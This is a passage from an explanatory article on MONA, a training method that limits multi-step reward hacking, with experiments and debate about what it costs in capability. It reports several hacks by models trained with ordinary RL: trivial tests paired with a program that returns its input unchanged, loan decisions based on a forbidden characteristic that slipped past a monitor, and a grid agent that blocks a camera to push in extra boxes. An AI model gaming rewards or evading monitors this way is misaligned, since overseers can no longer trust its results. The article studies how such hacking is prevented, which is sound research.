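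| One trivial test, ten times | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary RL trains the model to write trivial tests because they make the next step easier. MONA gives the model no incentive to prefer them, even though the overseer hasn't noticed the problem.

Standard process supervision lacks this property because RL usually passes rewards for later steps back to earlier ones. The closest earlier experiment is one arm of a study by Uesato and colleagues, which treated each step of a mathematics solution as its own episode. Approval must also come from a prediction, so step credit like ProCredit's does not qualify, because it depends on observed test results.

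### Three environments with a loophole

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments. In the two that use a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods received the same feedback. They differed only in whether the reward for the second step could influence the first.

| Environment | Scored reward | Intended performance |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, then code | ordinary RL higher | MONA higher, on hidden tests |
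| Loan decisions | ordinary RL higher | MONA near the best score the rules allow; ordinary RL breaks the rules |
| Camera Dropbox, a grid world | ordinary RL higher | MONA nearly always does the task as intended; ordinary RL seldom does |

By about 500 updates, the two methods had diverged in the coding environment. Asked to sort a list, the model trained with ordinary RL wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. The cheat earned slightly more reward than the correct answer because of a small penalty for long programs. Omitting the sorting call saved eight characters, which reduced the penalty by 0.016.

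By the definition above, MONA's capability cost was negative here. But Gemini could already solve these problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave it something to learn. Without that prompt, the MONA model learned nothing new. The experiment therefore shows that MONA can restore an ability the prompt had suppressed, which may be much easier than teaching a new one. The researchers also did not train a model with ordinary RL on the hidden tests, which would have shown how much capability MONA loses relative to ordinary RL when the reward has no loophole.

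The loan environment tests whether a model will base decisions on a personal characteristic that the rules forbid it to use. It is designed so that this characteristic always predicts the rewarded decision, while the permitted information predicts it 70% of the time. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that follows the rules can average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$. MONA averaged about that much, and ordinary RL averaged well above it without triggering a monitor that checked for mentions of the characteristic. When the researchers changed only the characteristic in each application, the ordinary RL model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's did not. If we compared only rewards, we would treat the whole difference as performance lost by using MONA, although nearly all of it came from the ordinary RL model breaking the rule.

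A variant of this experiment showed why approval must not depend on outcomes. The researchers let a frozen model finish the task after each first step and used the result as the approval. The trained model then learned to influence the frozen one, and the forbidden characteristic affected decisions again.

Camera Dropbox, which has more steps, puts an agent on a four-by-four grid, where it is supposed to push one box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The reward is 1 for each box, minus 0.01 for each move. If the intended route takes 6 moves and the hack takes 15, they earn 0.94 and 1.85 respectively. The designers' measure subtracts 1 for the second box instead of adding 1, so the intended route still scores 0.94 but the hack scores −0.15.

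The researchers varied the overseer's accuracy and how many steps ahead the training looked. When they added random errors to the approval, the one-step agent failed more often. Training that looked a few steps ahead made up for this, but the hack returned when training looked further ahead. In this grid world, choosing the horizon meant trading performance against safety, but that relation isn't guaranteed. Farquhar and colleagues construct a case in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

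The comparison favours MONA because all three environments contain a loophole that ordinary RL finds. The team also built an auction environment, where it expected agents trained with ordinary RL to collude on low prices. These agents tried colluding but settled on the same competitive bidding as agents trained with MONA, so MONA had no hacking to prevent.

### A learned overseer

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. A developer with such a policy would not need to train another. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) replaced this exact approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to lead to intended behaviour and to hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, Heath also calibrated the classifiers, adjusting their probabilities to match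 observed frequencies.

| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best calibrated learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that DeepMind released, so they confirm the published result without repeating the training. The third comes from a new run, in which the agent usually did neither the task nor the hack.

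Heath attributes this to under-optimization, meaning that training stopped before the agent had learned much. The run lasted 1,536 steps, while DeepMind's lasted about a million. An episode can take up to 50 steps, so the agent may have completed little more than 30 full-length episodes. Its average return on the designers' measure was −0.363, not far above the −0.50 an agent would get by wandering until time ran out.

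This also weakens the safety result. Blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes takes more skill than pushing in one, and an agent that rarely manages the easier task has little chance to discover the harder one. Heath raises the same concern and adds that the classifiers may have been too crude to train any coherent behaviour. Longer training could lead to competence or to hacking. Most of the runs also used a single random seed, so the 88-point shortfall from exact approval is not a reliable measure of the performance lost by using a learned overseer.

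### Whether the cost stays small

Farquhar and colleagues' case for a small cost is that foresight can come from approval instead of from later rewards. They prove two results that support it. If approval equals the value of the resulting position under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is just as good. If approval equals the value under some expert's policy $\mu$, then

$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s)\ge V_{\mu}(s)\quad\text{in every situation } s,$$

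so MONA does at least as well as perfect imitation of that expert. It can do better because at every step it picks the action with the best prospects, even if the expert would usually have picked another.

The main objection is that an overseer can't foresee the value of a strategy it would never have found. Suppose a game offers three moves:

| Move | Overseer's chance of winning from there | Best player's chance of winning from there |
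|---|---|---|
| The overseer's usual move | 50% | 55% |
| A better ordinary move | 60% | 65% |
| A surprising move | 20% | 90% |

A perfect copy of the overseer wins half its games. If approval equals the overseer's own chance of winning after a move, MONA takes the second move and wins at least 60% of its games. Outcome RL can discover that the third move wins 90%. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can miss such moves, and say it would struggle to find AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top players at first thought was a blunder.

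The MONA paper argues that judging a plan is usually easier than inventing it. The overseer does not have to know how it would finish the game, because it can listen to the agent's explanation, commission research or consult a stronger predictor before approving a move. But each of these can weaken the protection. An agent that explains itself has more opportunity to mislead the overseer within a single step, which MONA does not prevent. A stronger predictor might forecast a high reward because it has detected the hack, and the overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it.

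When the paper came out, critics also questioned whether MONA would work for a general computer-using agent, which might learn to please its judge without getting anything done. One of the researchers answered with the example of booking a restaurant table. If the judge wrongly approves a click on the menu, it can approve going back at the next step, so the agent may be inefficient but not useless. This answer assumes that mistakes are reversible and that the judge doesn't keep making the same one. The second assumption failed in the film-trailer experiment of Zhao, Cao and Hu, where the turn judge kept rewarding inspections of footage after they had stopped being useful.

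Another critic asked why the overseer should not choose the actions itself. MONA is useful only if the agent can propose better actions than the overseer would. The loan environment provides some evidence that it can, since the agent improved even though the same base model served as both agent and monitor. However, the agent's reward for the final decision came from known labels, not from the monitor. No experiment has compared MONA with an overseer that acts directly.

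Another argument is that MONA's performance penalty will shrink with practice, since designing good approval is a skill and a company that first tries MONA after an accident would probably do it badly. In some cases, MONA could outperform outcome RL even when nobody has noticed a hack. For example, outcome RL might teach a coding agent to leave out error checks because that makes programs faster, causing bugs that would appear only months later. Still, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when they considered serious multi-step hacking rare.

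Both sides agree that perfect approval would eliminate the loss in capability, but they disagree about how good approval can get on tasks where the agent knows more than its overseer, and an experiment in a grid world with a known solution can't resolve that disagreement.

### Costs measured in language models

Several of the earlier experiments measured how much performance language models lost on ordinary tasks, though none of them used MONA. Treating each step as its own episode lowered the single-attempt score of Uesato and colleagues' model by about three points, and on AppWorld a penalty for moving away from the base model lowered the score by at most about two. Lightman and colleagues' negative alignment tax is not comparable with these figures, because they did not train the model on step judgements.

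Shortening the horizon without adding approval can reduce performance more. In the ProCredit experiments, even a mild discount on later rewards lowered performance by up to 13 points. PivotRL still matched ordinary outcome RL on software engineering with a myopic reward, because its expert recordings supplied the foresight that an overseer would have to provide in MONA. This is the most encouraging result for myopic training on realistic tasks, but it does not test what happens when the agent surpasses its expert.

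Penalising detected cheating can also reduce performance if the detector is inaccurate. In the early runs with Qwen3-4B, penalising every attempt that truly cheated stopped the cheating, and the model then solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. When the researchers made the detector wrong 30% of the time, the penalty also fell on honest solutions and coding performance dropped. Noisy approval produced the same pattern in Camera Dropbox.

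MONA itself has been tested on language models only in two-step tasks with a built-in loophole. Only the grid-world experiments measured the effects of approval errors, longer horizons and a learned overseer. Farquhar and colleagues tried more realistic settings early in the project, but found it hard to get even ordinary multi-step RL working on language models.
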